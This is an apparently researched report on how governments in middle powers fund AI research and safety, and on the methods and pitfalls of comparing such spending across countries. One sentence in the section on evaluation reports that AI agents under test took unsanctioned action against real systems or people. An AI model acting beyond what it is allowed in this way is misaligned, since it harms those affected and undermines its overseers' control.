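# Public funding for AI research and safety in middle powers: how countries are compared and what the comparison shows

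## Middle powers and how governments pay for AI

Governments put money into artificial intelligence (AI) by funding university research, buying software, building supercomputers and taking shares in companies. Critics often say that a government spends too little on AI, or on making AI safe, and usually support this by comparing the country with others. Governments of mid-sized economies, which the policy literature calls middle powers, often face this criticism.

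### Which states count as middle powers

In discussions of AI funding, a middle power is a state with significant economic and diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI spending. The term is much older than AI, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on which states it covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria: material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how a state describes itself in its diplomacy.

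Writers on AI have mostly narrowed the term "middle power". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, is about sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to develop, run or control AI in line with its own interests, and the programmes meant to secure that ability. The paper defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aim to influence how AI develops. This group is very mixed, and the examples in the paper's table range from Singapore, which ranked third of 83 countries in the news outlet Tortoise's 2024 Global AI Index, to Vietnam, which ranked fifty-eighth.

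Schwab and colleagues instead ignore wealth and define an AI middle power as a country that has influence over how others deploy and regulate AI but hosts no frontier developer. By this they mean that no company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold taken from a 2025 California law. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train their own models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold. Kenya and Nigeria also meet the definition, though they would hardly qualify on spending. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, prefers the label "technological swing states" for some middle powers caught up in the US–China rivalry.

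Whether the United Kingdom counts as a middle power depends on the definition. It has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which usually make it a great power in older usage. If countries with frontier AI developers are excluded, Britain qualifies only if Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is counted as part of its American parent. British ministers have been a little guarded about the term. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called in April 2026 for closer work with "so-called middle power nations", according to Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall talks up work with ‘middle power nations’ on sovereign tech*. Later that year, twenty countries and the European Union issued a joint statement calling for controls on frontier models, which Britain did not sign. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) nevertheless treats Britain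 as a middle power.

India's government rejects any second-rank label. When the head of the International Monetary Fund placed India in a second group of AI economies at Davos in January 2026, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, replied that it was "clearly in the first" and cited a Stanford ranking that put India third (Business Standard, *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung*). The United Arab Emirates is also hard to classify, because it looks bigger than most middle powers in money but smaller in nearly everything else. Its population is small, but Chatham House records a commitment to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) calls it an emerging AI power because of its state coordination, long-term planning and sovereign capital.

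The examples below come mainly from the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, India and the European Union. The EU is not a state, but it funds AI from its own budget in addition to what its members spend. This report uses the United States as the benchmark because most published comparisons do.

### The forms that public money takes

Public AI funding is money a government provides for AI through grants, contracts, public institutes, computing facilities, equity stakes or tax relief. These forms differ in what the government gets back, and a single programme may combine several.

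A grant pays a university or company to do work that the government wants done but will not own. Computer Weekly reported that in April 2026 the British government opened applications for grants of £1 million to £9 million from its Sovereign AI Fund, at first for valuable datasets and automated laboratories. Under a procurement contract, a ministry or hospital system pays a supplier for an AI product or service. *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts British public AI contracts at $1.6 billion from 2013 to 2024, against $505 million for Germany and $320 million for France. Whether all of that counts as support for AI is debatable, since a government might otherwise have bought other software to do the same job.

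A public institute is a standing body with its own staff and budget. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is the best-known example among middle powers. Governments also pay for computing facilities, either by building supercomputers or by subsidising access to chips that someone else owns. India subsidises access, and UNI's *India democratising AI with subsidised GPUs, skills, regulation push* quotes the minister as saying users pay a third of the global price.

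When a government takes an equity stake, it buys part of a company and may later sell it at a profit or a loss. The British Sovereign AI Fund both takes equity stakes and makes grants. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* describes it as a state-backed venture unit that has invested in several British firms, including the model developer Ineffable Intelligence. That article gives the fund's size as €500 million, while ITPro's *The UK is in prime position to become a global leader* gives it as £500 million, which is noticeably more. Small errors like this are common in press reports of AI spending, and they get repeated in comparisons.

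Tax relief is the least visible form of public funding. If a company spends £1 million on AI research and the law grants a 20 per cent credit, the company pays £200,000 less tax. The treasury gives up that money without choosing a project or signing a contract, and the annual cost depends on how many companies claim.

### From announcement to payment

Figures for the same programme can differ greatly depending on the stage at which its funding is measured. A commitment is money that a government has announced, an appropriation is money that the legislature has authorised by law, and an outlay is money that the government has paid out.

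In an invented example, a prime minister announces a commitment in March of "one billion for AI over five years". The small print shows that 200 million of it appeared in an earlier plan and that the government expects private companies to contribute another 250 million, which leaves 550 million in new public money. In the autumn, the legislature passes a budget for the coming year with an appropriation of 100 million for the programme. The ministry then writes rules, invites bids and spends nine months judging them. It signs agreements worth 80 million and pays in instalments as the winners complete their work. By the end of the first budget year, it has paid 30 million, which is the outlay.

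Three journalists could now report figures of a billion, 100 million and 30 million, and each could defend the number. The gap may close as the ministry pays the remaining instalments, or it may become permanent if a new government cancels the last years of the plan. Comparing one country's announcement with another's payments therefore shows very little about which of them spends more.

Sources use "commitment" in different ways. When Stanford HAI writes that Britain "committed" $454.4 million in 2024, it is counting contracts, which are much firmer than pledges made in speeches. EU budget law also uses the term more strictly, to mean a legal undertaking to pay.

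Programmes move through these stages slowly. The Dutch government's AI strategy sets aside €120 million for a European AI project, but the money becomes available only from 2027, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). The EU's plan for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, has taken longer. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the EU announced an effort in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories, and the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026, with up to €10 billion of EU and national money. Brookings concludes that the public commitment shrank between the two dates. That is true only if the original €20 billion was all public money, and plans to "mobilise" a sum usually count on private investors for part of it. Opening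 a tender does not pay out any money, and the Commission was still inviting bids seventeen months after the announcement.

### Frontier models, compute and safety research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks, unlike a system built only to read X-rays, for example. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, so they tend to use the amount of computation used in training. California's threshold is the 10²⁶ operations mentioned above, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

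Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. It is expensive, and its ownership is concentrated. Kendall (2026) said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. A government can have access to compute without owning it. Chatham House describes British policy as distinguishing between compute that the state owns or allocates, private compute in Britain, and capacity abroad available through foreign partners.

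Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can then run the model on their own machines and adapt it without sending data to the developer. Running it still takes compute, and the developer may keep the training data secret. Brookings points out that Chinese developers release some open-weight models that come close to the frontier, which weakens the case for governments to pay for another domestic general-purpose model.

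AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Some of it is technical, such as working out why a model produces a given answer or keeping it reliable when someone tries to trick it. Some concerns how companies build, test and monitor their systems. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some people use "AI safety" only for the most advanced systems, while others include weaker systems, or questions of ethics and bias. That choice alone can considerably change the size of a budget line for "AI safety".

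Much of this government funding goes to evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testing can itself cause problems. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

### The scale of the gap

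Stanford HAI estimates that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025. That is fourteen times the total it counts for US public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, about $20.4 billion. The AI contracts it found from European governments over the same twelve years total about $3.7 billion.

These totals cover only some of the forms described above, and private investment differs from public spending. A government that funds basic research or tests models for danger has different aims from a venture capitalist, so the ratio is not a guide to how much it should spend. But the ratio does show that a middle power cannot expect to catch up by spending. Brookings describes national projects as typically "in the low billions" and says that five American technology companies expect capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

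A few announcements are far larger than most. Besides the Emirati $200 billion, Chatham House cites $75 billion that South Korea announced for sovereign AI in June 2025. Both are commitments rather than annual budgets, so they aren't directly comparable with a single year's investment. China's reported private investment in 2025 was only $12.4 billion, but Brookings notes that this leaves out much of the money that the Chinese state directs.

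### How the comparisons began

Governments were funding AI research long before anyone ranked them on safety spending. Those rankings date back to November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The attending governments issued a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and the British and American governments each launched an AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced models. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed early in 2024.

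At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. The first members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. CSIS reported that autumn that Canada and South Korea had only announced plans for their institutes, and it took the presence of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were to come. The Seoul statement suggested shared research and jointly developed tests but set no specific goals for the network.

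The British body became the AI Security Institute in 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network had brought together public bodies with similar tasks in different countries, which made it natural to ask how much each government paid for its own.

Meanwhile, governments began budgeting for sovereign AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, described AI as a question of sovereignty, and by early 2026 Chatham House counted dozens of countries with a national AI strategy. State-backed supercomputers are easier to count than government spending. Stanford HAI finds that the number of these machines built for AI rose from 3 to 44 in Europe and Central Asia between 2018 and 2025. By then China had 85, North America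 41, and East Asia and the Pacific outside China 27. Ministers now justify such projects partly by the danger of relying on foreign suppliers, so a low figure in an international table can now suggest that a country is exposed to that danger, as well as that it is making little effort.

Public funding for AI in middle powers raises three questions. The first is how to measure what a government spends on AI, and what makes two countries' totals comparable. The second is whether low public spending leaves a country dependent on AI systems that others control. The third is whether public money for safety research makes those systems safer.

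## Four ways to measure what a government spends on AI

No statistical office yet publishes a total for what its government spends on AI. Governments organise their budgets by department and purpose, such as health or defence, and AI spending cuts across these categories. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the rules countries follow when they calculate GDP, which lists AI as an asset for the first time. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, expect the first national estimates under those rules by 2029 or 2030.

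Until then, researchers have to estimate. They have read descriptions of publicly funded research, added up government contracts and grants, taken a share of much broader spending totals, and listed individual projects. Depending on the method, annual figures for Europe alone range from about €0.3 billion to €257 billion.

### Reading project records

Most research agencies keep a database of the projects they fund, with a short abstract for each. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that compiles economic statistics, used such abstracts in a 2021 working paper, *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*. The pilot, known as Fundstat, covered research and development (R&D) projects in 13 funding databases from the EU and eight countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom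 and the United States.

A program searched each project's abstract for AI terms and marked the project as AI-related or not, so the result depends heavily on the list of terms. OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* describes how the team built the list. They first merged two existing lists, one from the medical subject headings of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one from an earlier academic paper. They then used word2vec, a standard language tool, to turn each term into a vector, a row of numbers calculated from the words that usually appear near the term. Terms used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The team also calculated vectors for the words in AI journals, kept the words whose vectors were close to those of the starting list, and deleted any that were too ambiguous. They then repeated the search on the funding databases to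 find terms that the journals might have missed.

Finally, they split the list into core and non-core terms. Core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", point clearly to AI, while non-core terms have a second meaning. For example, a "neural network" may be a computer program or a piece of brain tissue. They counted an abstract as AI-related if it contained at least one core term or at least two non-core terms.

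This rule can include projects that don't involve AI and miss ones that do. It counts a neuroscience project whose abstract happens to use two ambiguous terms, even if the project has nothing to do with computers, and misses a crop scientist who trains an image classifier but writes only about "automated detection of blight". The OECD finished the list by 2021, so it lacks vocabulary that came later. Because each project is either counted or not, a large cancer study with a small machine-learning component presumably adds its whole budget to the total. The OECD deliberately counts projects that only use existing AI tools, as long as they contribute something new to another field.

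The AI-related funding that the OECD found rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. These figures overstate the growth somewhat, because some of the databases do not cover the whole period. Funding from the nine funders with comparable records roughly quadrupled, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. Two American agencies, NIH and the National Science Foundation, provided more than three quarters of all the money the study found, but by 2019 the European Commission's programmes had become the largest single source, after EU funding doubled in one year. British funders ranked high by share of budget. The research councils and Innovate UK, which funds business research, each put between 10 and 15 per cent of their research money into AI projects in 2019.

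Fundstat uses data on individual projects, so it can also show what kind of AI research a government pays for. But its coverage is narrow. Its 13 funders do not include DARPA, the US military's research agency. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank on technology policy, names DARPA, NIH and the National Science Foundation as sources of essential AI advances. Fundstat also leaves out supercomputers, procurement, equity stakes and tax relief, and it has no data for South Korea, Singapore or India.

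The OECD does not appear to have published a newer AI total from the database, so the series stops three years before the release of ChatGPT. The OECD still uses the database for other questions. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) uses a machine-learning model to find research in the database that is relevant to the UN's development goals.

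### Counting awards

Governments also publish many of the contracts they sign, and Stanford HAI searches those records for awards related to AI. It uses the federal procurement database for the United States. For Europe it uses Tenders Electronic Daily, where EU countries advertise large public contracts, and several British equivalents. The published method lists these sources but doesn't explain how Stanford HAI decides that an award concerns AI, so outsiders can't easily judge how many awards the count wrongly includes or misses.

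Recorded public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024 was $20.4 billion in the United States and $3.7 billion in Europe, but most of that gap comes from differences in the available data. The American total consists of $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $650 million in "other transaction agreements", a more flexible kind of deal that US agencies often use for research and prototypes. Europe has no systematic grant data, so its total covers only contracts, and it nearly equals the American total for contracts. In 2024, Europe's contract total was higher, at about $1.25 billion against $0.7 billion.

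Even this narrower comparison has a problem, because the two sides record different stages of spending. The American data show obligations, which are legally binding promises to pay, made after appropriation and before outlay. If a general IT contract from 2015 first includes AI work in 2021, Stanford HAI counts only the obligations from that point on. In Europe, many contracts are framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for later purchases. If a health ministry signs a four-year framework worth up to €50 million and then orders €12 million of software, the published record shows €50 million and may never show the €12 million. Stanford HAI acknowledges this difference and therefore presents the two regions separately, but people who quote the totals tend to leave out the warning.

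A few very large awards seem to account for much of the UK's $1.6 billion total. Its 738 contracts average about $2.2 million, but the median is below $500,000. Some of the large awards could be spending ceilings that the buyers never reached.

Other counts of awards have the same problem. Fonteneau and colleagues cite a 2024 Brookings study that found that US federal AI spending rose by $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023. That increase is more than the total the AI Index finds in federal AI contracts over twelve years. The most likely explanation is that Brookings counted the maximum that contracts could be worth.

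Counting awards works best for money that a government has legally promised to outside suppliers and researchers. It misses civil servants' pay, public laboratories' core budgets, equity stakes and tax relief. It also includes a lot of military buying. The US Department of Defense accounts for 73 per cent of the American contracts and other transaction agreements by value, and most middle powers have no comparable military budget.

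### Taking a share of national accounts

Fonteneau and colleagues, in a joint project of the OECD and the European Commission, avoid looking for AI projects altogether. They start with official totals for broad kinds of spending, such as all software or all R&D, and then estimate how much of each is for AI. They do this with an AI intensity coefficient, a share such as AI patents divided by all patents. The formula is a sum over ten items:

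AI spending = (E₁ × k₁) + (E₂ × k₂) + … + (E₁₀ × k₁₀)

Here E is a country's total spending on an item and k is the coefficient for that item. For R&D, the coefficient is the average of AI's share of the country's patents and AI's share of its scientific publications. For hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, it is the number of AI patents divided by the number of information and communication technology (ICT) patents. For the pay of ICT specialists, it is the proportion of these workers who specialise in AI.

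In an invented country, public bodies spend €4 billion on R&D, €2 billion on software and €5 billion on ICT specialists. The country's inventors file 2,000 patents, of which 240 are for ICT and 60 of those are for AI. AI therefore makes up 3 per cent of all patents and 25 per cent of ICT patents. It also makes up 13 per cent of publications, and 15 per cent of ICT specialists work on AI. The calculation is then:

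- R&D: €4 billion × 8 per cent (the average of 3 and 13) = €0.32 billion
- Software: €2 billion × 25 per cent = €0.50 billion
- Specialists' pay: €5 billion × 15 per cent = €0.75 billion

The estimate for public AI spending totals €1.57 billion. If one company started to file its 24 AI patents through a foreign subsidiary, AI's share of ICT patents would fall to 36 out of 216, or about 17 per cent, and its share of all patents would fall to just under 2 per cent. The estimate would drop to about €1.38 billion, even though no public body had changed its budget.

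For the EU in 2023, Fonteneau and colleagues arrive at €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. They assign €188 billion to the private sector and €69 billion to the public sector. The public part breaks down as follows, if their percentages are converted into euros:

| Item | What determines the AI share | Public sector, EU, 2023 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of ICT specialists | AI specialists among ICT specialists | 48.5 |
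| Software and databases | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 7.9 |
| R&D | AI's share of patents and of publications | 5.4 |
| Computer hardware | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 2.7 |
| Organisation, brand and design | AI's share of patents | 1.9 |
| Telecommunications equipment | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 1.2 |
| Staff training | AI's share of patents | 1.1 |
| Pay of university teachers | AI's share of degree programmes | 0.3 |

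About 70 per cent of the public total is therefore estimated pay. National accounts would normally count as investment only the part of a programmer's pay that goes into creating software. Fonteneau and colleagues count all of it for AI specialists because, they argue, AI is still immature and developing fast. That is defensible, but their estimate of the number of AI specialists is less reliable. They had no country-level count, so they used the number of places on university courses with AI content in 2020–21 instead. By this measure, 57 per cent of Romania's ICT specialists are AI specialists, compared with 24 per cent of Germany's and none of Slovenia's. The researchers also don't explain in their published steps how they divided the specialists between public and private employers, and the public sector's share of the pay, nearly half, looks high.

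"Public" spending here means all spending in public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. A private hospital's software therefore counts as public, while a government grant to a robotics company would appear, if at all, as private. The researchers applied the same coefficients to both sectors, which assumes that AI makes up the same share of a tax office's software budget as of a bank's. Several countries also lacked data on the public–private split, so for German hardware and telecommunications equipment, the researchers used the ratios of Austria and Sweden. The €69 billion is thus an estimate of AI-related activity in mostly public sectors, and only loosely measures what governments provide for AI.

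#### Patents as a stand-in for spending

The calculation relies on patent data for nearly every item except pay. It assumes that patents reflect the technology on offer and that buyers purchase it in roughly the same proportions. If 15 per cent of software patents are for AI, about 15 per cent of software purchases should be too. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that this is a rough method.

For middle powers, the method's biggest weakness is probably that it can miss spending on imported AI. A country that buys most of its AI from American companies may spend heavily but have few AI patents. The method would give it a low figure, which a critic could read as a lack of effort. Fonteneau and colleagues mention this gap. Patent habits also differ, since some developers publish their work openly instead of patenting it, and countries have different rules on what can be patented. The researchers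 consider these rules and habits fairly similar within Europe, but less so in Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

It is also hard to tell which patents are about AI. The OECD counts a patent if it falls into a core AI class, or if it falls into a related class and mentions AI keywords. Hötte (2022) compares classification methods in *Measuring artificial intelligence* and concludes that policymakers should consider several of them. Hötte also finds that a few firms hold most AI patents, whichever method is used. A national coefficient may therefore reflect where those firms file more than what a government buys.

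The method can produce absurd results for small countries. Lithuania's coefficient for AI patents relative to ICT patents is 1.333, which is possible because the researchers defined the two groups separately, so an AI patent need not count as an ICT patent. As a result, Lithuania's estimated spending on AI software exceeds its spending on all software. Slovenia, Slovakia and Romania had no AI patents in 2021, so their estimated spending on AI software and hardware is zero. Slovenia's total for 2023 is €69 million, compared with more than €1 billion for Estonia, which has a smaller economy. Coefficients such as 0.333, 0.500 and 1.333 suggest that the estimates for some countries depend on only a handful of patents.

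Fonteneau and colleagues tested how much this affects the results by adding other indicators, such as AI specialists and degree programmes. The EU total fell by only 6 per cent, to about €242 billion, and the ranking of countries stayed fairly stable. Estimates for individual countries changed more, with France's falling from €44 billion to €37 billion and Romania's rising from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion. The method is therefore better at ranking countries than at estimating how much each one spends.

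The range of €220 billion to €294 billion makes the estimate look more precise than it is. To calculate it, the researchers multiplied each coefficient by one plus, or one minus, its standard deviation across countries. The ratio of AI patents to ICT patents varies a lot between countries, so this shifts the equipment figures by 25 per cent in each direction. AI's share of all patents is small everywhere, so its standard deviation is also small and the figures based on it hardly change, however badly that share might reflect spending. The range therefore measures only how much the coefficients differ between countries and doesn't account for any error from using patents to estimate spending.

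The method does treat every country alike, which is an advantage for international comparison. Its results for public-sector AI R&D in 2023 are about €23 billion for the United States, €5.4 billion for the EU, €2.1 billion for the United Kingdom, and €1.2 billion each for Canada and Japan. The British figure comes from a table that gives €5 billion for public and private AI R&D together. The paper's text gives about €10 billion, and OECD's *Measuring AI investment* repeats that number. The table is more specific and probably right.

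A rough check is also possible for the United States, because the AI Index covers American research grants. The index counts about $4.9 billion in federal AI awards of all kinds for 2023, a fifth of what the coefficients imply for public R&D alone. Some of the difference is research that public bodies do in-house or that states and universities pay for. The rest must come from how broadly each method defines AI. The coefficients treat about one in seven scientific publications in the average EU country as AI-related, which seems high.

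### Listing projects

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, lists individual government-backed projects that aim to give a country its own AI capability. It leaves out the United States and China. It includes only projects that started or were announced on or after 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, and older facilities with new AI investment since then.

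A project must pass three tests to be included in the CNAS index. First, the government must give material support, which requires both a formal document, such as a law, contract or memorandum of understanding, and a contribution, such as money, land, tax credits or computing time. A minister's endorsement in a press release is not enough. Second, the project must have sovereign intent, meaning that its stated aim treats domestic AI capacity as an asset for national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture. Third, it must involve a substantial deployment of AI infrastructure, models or data. For infrastructure, the public contribution must be at least $2 million and the machines must normally be located in the country or its region. For models and datasets, the minimum contribution is $250,000. CNAS keeps these thresholds low to avoid treating a poor country's small budget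 as a lack of ambition.

Many projects have no published budget. For these, CNAS looks for a documented route by which public money reaches the project and for signs of scale, such as the amount of hardware or the size of the model. It therefore requires different evidence for secretive governments than for open ones. CNAS says it accepts this because strict thresholds would filter countries by how they report spending.

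The index's exclusions limit its use as a measure of public AI funding. CNAS leaves out research grants unless they directly pay for a national capability, such as shared compute or a public model. It leaves out ordinary purchases of commercial AI, which make up an unknown but possibly large part of the contracts in the Stanford data. It also leaves out regulation and governance frameworks that involve no investment in technology. A safety institute that tests other people's models would probably fall outside the index too, so a country could double its spending on university AI research and safety testing without changing its rank.

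The advantage of the CNAS list is that it covers countries the other methods miss, including India and South Korea, and readers can see what they are comparing. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data up to June 2026, lists 184 projects. Projects in the Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 per cent of the disclosed investment, and those in the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds.

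Those percentages are less reliable than the list itself. CNAS notes that its totals mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the source documents don't reliably separate them. Disclosure also varies between projects. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud adds $3.54 billion to the total, while South Korea's A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model that a consortium led by SK Telecom built under a government programme, adds nothing because the public contribution is undisclosed. The number of projects is therefore a more reliable measure, although it gives a supercomputer the same weight as a small language dataset.

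### Why the figures for Europe differ so much

Other estimates for Europe help show why the figures differ. AI Watch, a project of the European Commission's research centre, estimated total AI investment in the EU at €12.7 billion to €16 billion for 2020. Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, collected records from EU funding sources and found about €10 billion for AI projects between 2014 and 2020. Fonteneau and colleagues cite both estimates. In 2021, the Commission planned to put at least €1 billion a year into AI from its Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes.

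| Source | Figure | Average per year | Area and period | Type of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonteneau and colleagues, total | €257 billion | €257 billion | EU, 2023 | Estimated share of broad spending, public and private |
| Fonteneau and colleagues, public part | €69 billion | €69 billion | EU, 2023 | Estimated share, mostly staff pay |
| AI Watch | €12.7–16 billion | €12.7–16 billion | EU, 2020 | Estimated share of broad spending, public and private |
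| Eticas | €10 billion | €1.4 billion | EU-level funds, 2014–2020 | Money for individual projects |
| European Commission | €1 billion a year | €1 billion | Two EU programmes, 2021–2027 | Planned funding |
| Stanford HAI | $3.7 billion | $0.3 billion | European countries including the UK, 2013–2024 | Contracts, often at their ceiling |

CNAS publishes no comparable total for Europe, and Fundstat's results combine EU programmes with those of individual countries.

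The gap between €257 billion and AI Watch's €12.7–16 billion is surprising, because both estimates scale national accounts and the newer method builds on earlier work at the same Commission research centre. Most of the gap must come from the method rather than from three years of growth. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate that AI spending on software and databases rose by €39 billion between 2019 and 2023, to €67 billion. That puts this item alone at about €28 billion in 2019, well above AI Watch's total for all items a year later. Fonteneau and colleagues say their broad definition of AI may make their results look high.

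The EU aims for €20 billion a year of public and private AI investment by 2030. OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* describes this target as "largely met" in 2023, based on the €257 billion figure. That figure is about thirteen times the target, which is better evidence that the two numbers measure different things than that the EU met its target. By AI Watch's narrower count, the EU was still slightly short of the target in 2020.

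To compare the €69 billion of public money with the Commission's €1 billion, we first need to remove the pay of ICT specialists, which leaves about €20 billion. Most of that goes on equipment, software and items such as organisation and training, which research programmes mostly don't fund. The remaining €5.4 billion is for R&D, about five times the Commission's figure. That ratio is quite plausible, because the €5.4 billion covers all public-sector AI research, the €1 billion covers only two Commission programmes, and national governments fund far more research than the EU does. The figures don't contradict each other once their scope is similar, although this doesn't prove that either is accurate.

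Estimates of contract spending are harder to reconcile. The coefficients imply that public bodies in the EU spent almost €12 billion on AI-related hardware, software and telecommunications equipment in 2023. Stanford HAI's AI Index finds less than $0.7 billion in AI contracts for that year, even though it includes the United Kingdom and records many contracts at their maximum value. The Index counts a purchase only if the contract is identifiably about AI, while the coefficients count a fixed share of every purchase as AI, including purchases of routers and payroll systems. The true amount is probably between the two, since office software increasingly comes with AI features that no contract mentions, but neither method shows where.

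The Eticas and Commission figures are much closer to each other, at €1.4 billion and €1 billion a year, because both count only money from EU institutions. But Eticas added up funding for projects under an earlier budget and included a wider set of EU funds, while the Commission's figure is the minimum it planned to spend from two programmes in the next budget.

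## How national totals are made comparable

The European estimates were closer once they covered the same kind of funding. Countries also differ in size, prices and budget periods, and governments often announce the same money more than once. Researchers can adjust for all of this, but each adjustment can change which country ranks highest.

### Population, GDP and research budgets

Normalisation means dividing a national total by population, GDP or another base, so that a large country doesn't lead simply because it is large. The right base depends on what the figure is meant to show.

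Spending per person is a good way to compare countries on things that have to grow with the population, such as training teachers or putting AI tools into clinics, but it works badly for large fixed costs. If Singapore, Britain and India each paid $100 million for the same supercomputer, the cost would be about $16 per person in Singapore, $1.45 in Britain and 7 cents in India. Training a frontier model takes as many chips in a country of six million people as in one of a billion, so a small country could spend more per person than any other and still be unable to afford to train one.

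Dividing spending by GDP shows how large it is relative to a country's economy. India and Britain have economies of roughly the same size at market exchange rates, so a $1 billion programme would equal about 0.025 per cent of GDP in either. Per person, it would come to about $14 in Britain and 70 cents in India. The ratio to GDP is misleading where GDP is a poor measure of national income, as in Ireland, where foreign multinationals book large profits. It also rises in a recession, when GDP falls, even if spending stays the same.

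Dividing a country's public AI funding by its total public research spending shows how much priority AI gets within research. A country with a tiny research budget can score highly on this measure with very little AI money. The ratio is also misleading when the AI money comes from outside the research budget. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), known as AI for All, includes C$500 million for a state-owned bank's scheme to help small firms finance AI tools and another C$500 million for regional agencies to speed up adoption and commercialisation. Neither is mainly research, so dividing the whole strategy's funding by Canada's research budget would produce a percentage with no clear meaning.

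### Exchange rates and local prices

Market exchange rates suit goods bought abroad, but they change constantly. The Executive Brief's *Canada puts CA$1 billion behind sovereign AI to loosen America's grip* converted C$1 billion to $719 million when the strategy came out in June 2026. After the November budget, Biometric Update's *Canada announces $1B in funding for digital overhaul of public services* converted the same sum to about $698 million. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), the initial investment in AI for All was C$2.7 billion. That is $1.94 billion at the June rate and $1.88 billion at the later one, so a table in US dollars would show a cut of nearly $60 million even though the amount in Canadian dollars had not changed.

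The usual alternative to market exchange rates is purchasing power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which a standard basket of goods and services would cost the same in two countries. Many prices are lower in India than in the United States, so Indian sums look larger when converted at PPP. India's GDP is about four times as big at PPP as at market rates.

AI programmes buy both chips, which sell at world prices, and the work of researchers, who earn local wages. Take an invented country where local prices are a third of American ones, and whose government spends the equivalent of $100 million at market rates:

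- It spends $60 million on chips at $30,000 each and gets 2,000 of them, as an American buyer would.
- It spends $40 million on researchers at $40,000 a year and gets 1,000 years of work, which would cost $120 million in the United States.

At market exchange rates, the programme is worth $100 million, which undervalues the researchers. At purchasing power parity, it is worth $300 million, which overstates the number of chips at 6,000. Converting the spending on researchers and chips separately gives $180 million, but headline totals rarely include the breakdown this requires.

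Even for salaries, PPP can overstate what a government's money buys, because leading AI researchers can move. The Canadian strategy describes every major economy as trying to attract the same people, partly with higher pay. A government that wants to keep them has to pay closer to international salaries.

### From multi-year pledges to annual figures

The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced a five-year horizon for AI for All but no total budget, so others have calculated their own totals. Gowling WLG's C$2.7 billion averages C$540 million a year over five years. The technology news site BetaKit counted C$2.3 billion, or C$460 million a year, and cites that total in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. The Executive Brief reported only C$1 billion, or C$200 million a year, for business adoption and domestic AI companies.

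Some of the strategy's larger items can reasonably be counted in different ways. The two C$500 million schemes above, a C$700 million increase in computing subsidies and a C$500 million growth fund add up to C$2.2 billion. But the first of the two schemes involves financing that firms would presumably have to repay, and the growth fund may take equity stakes. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, describes this as a change for a government that has usually offered grants or loan-like financing. The strategy also promises C$200 million for a health "mission" and C$100 million each for two health-data projects. The money for the projects could be part of the mission's C$200 million or separate from it, a difference of C$200 million in the total.

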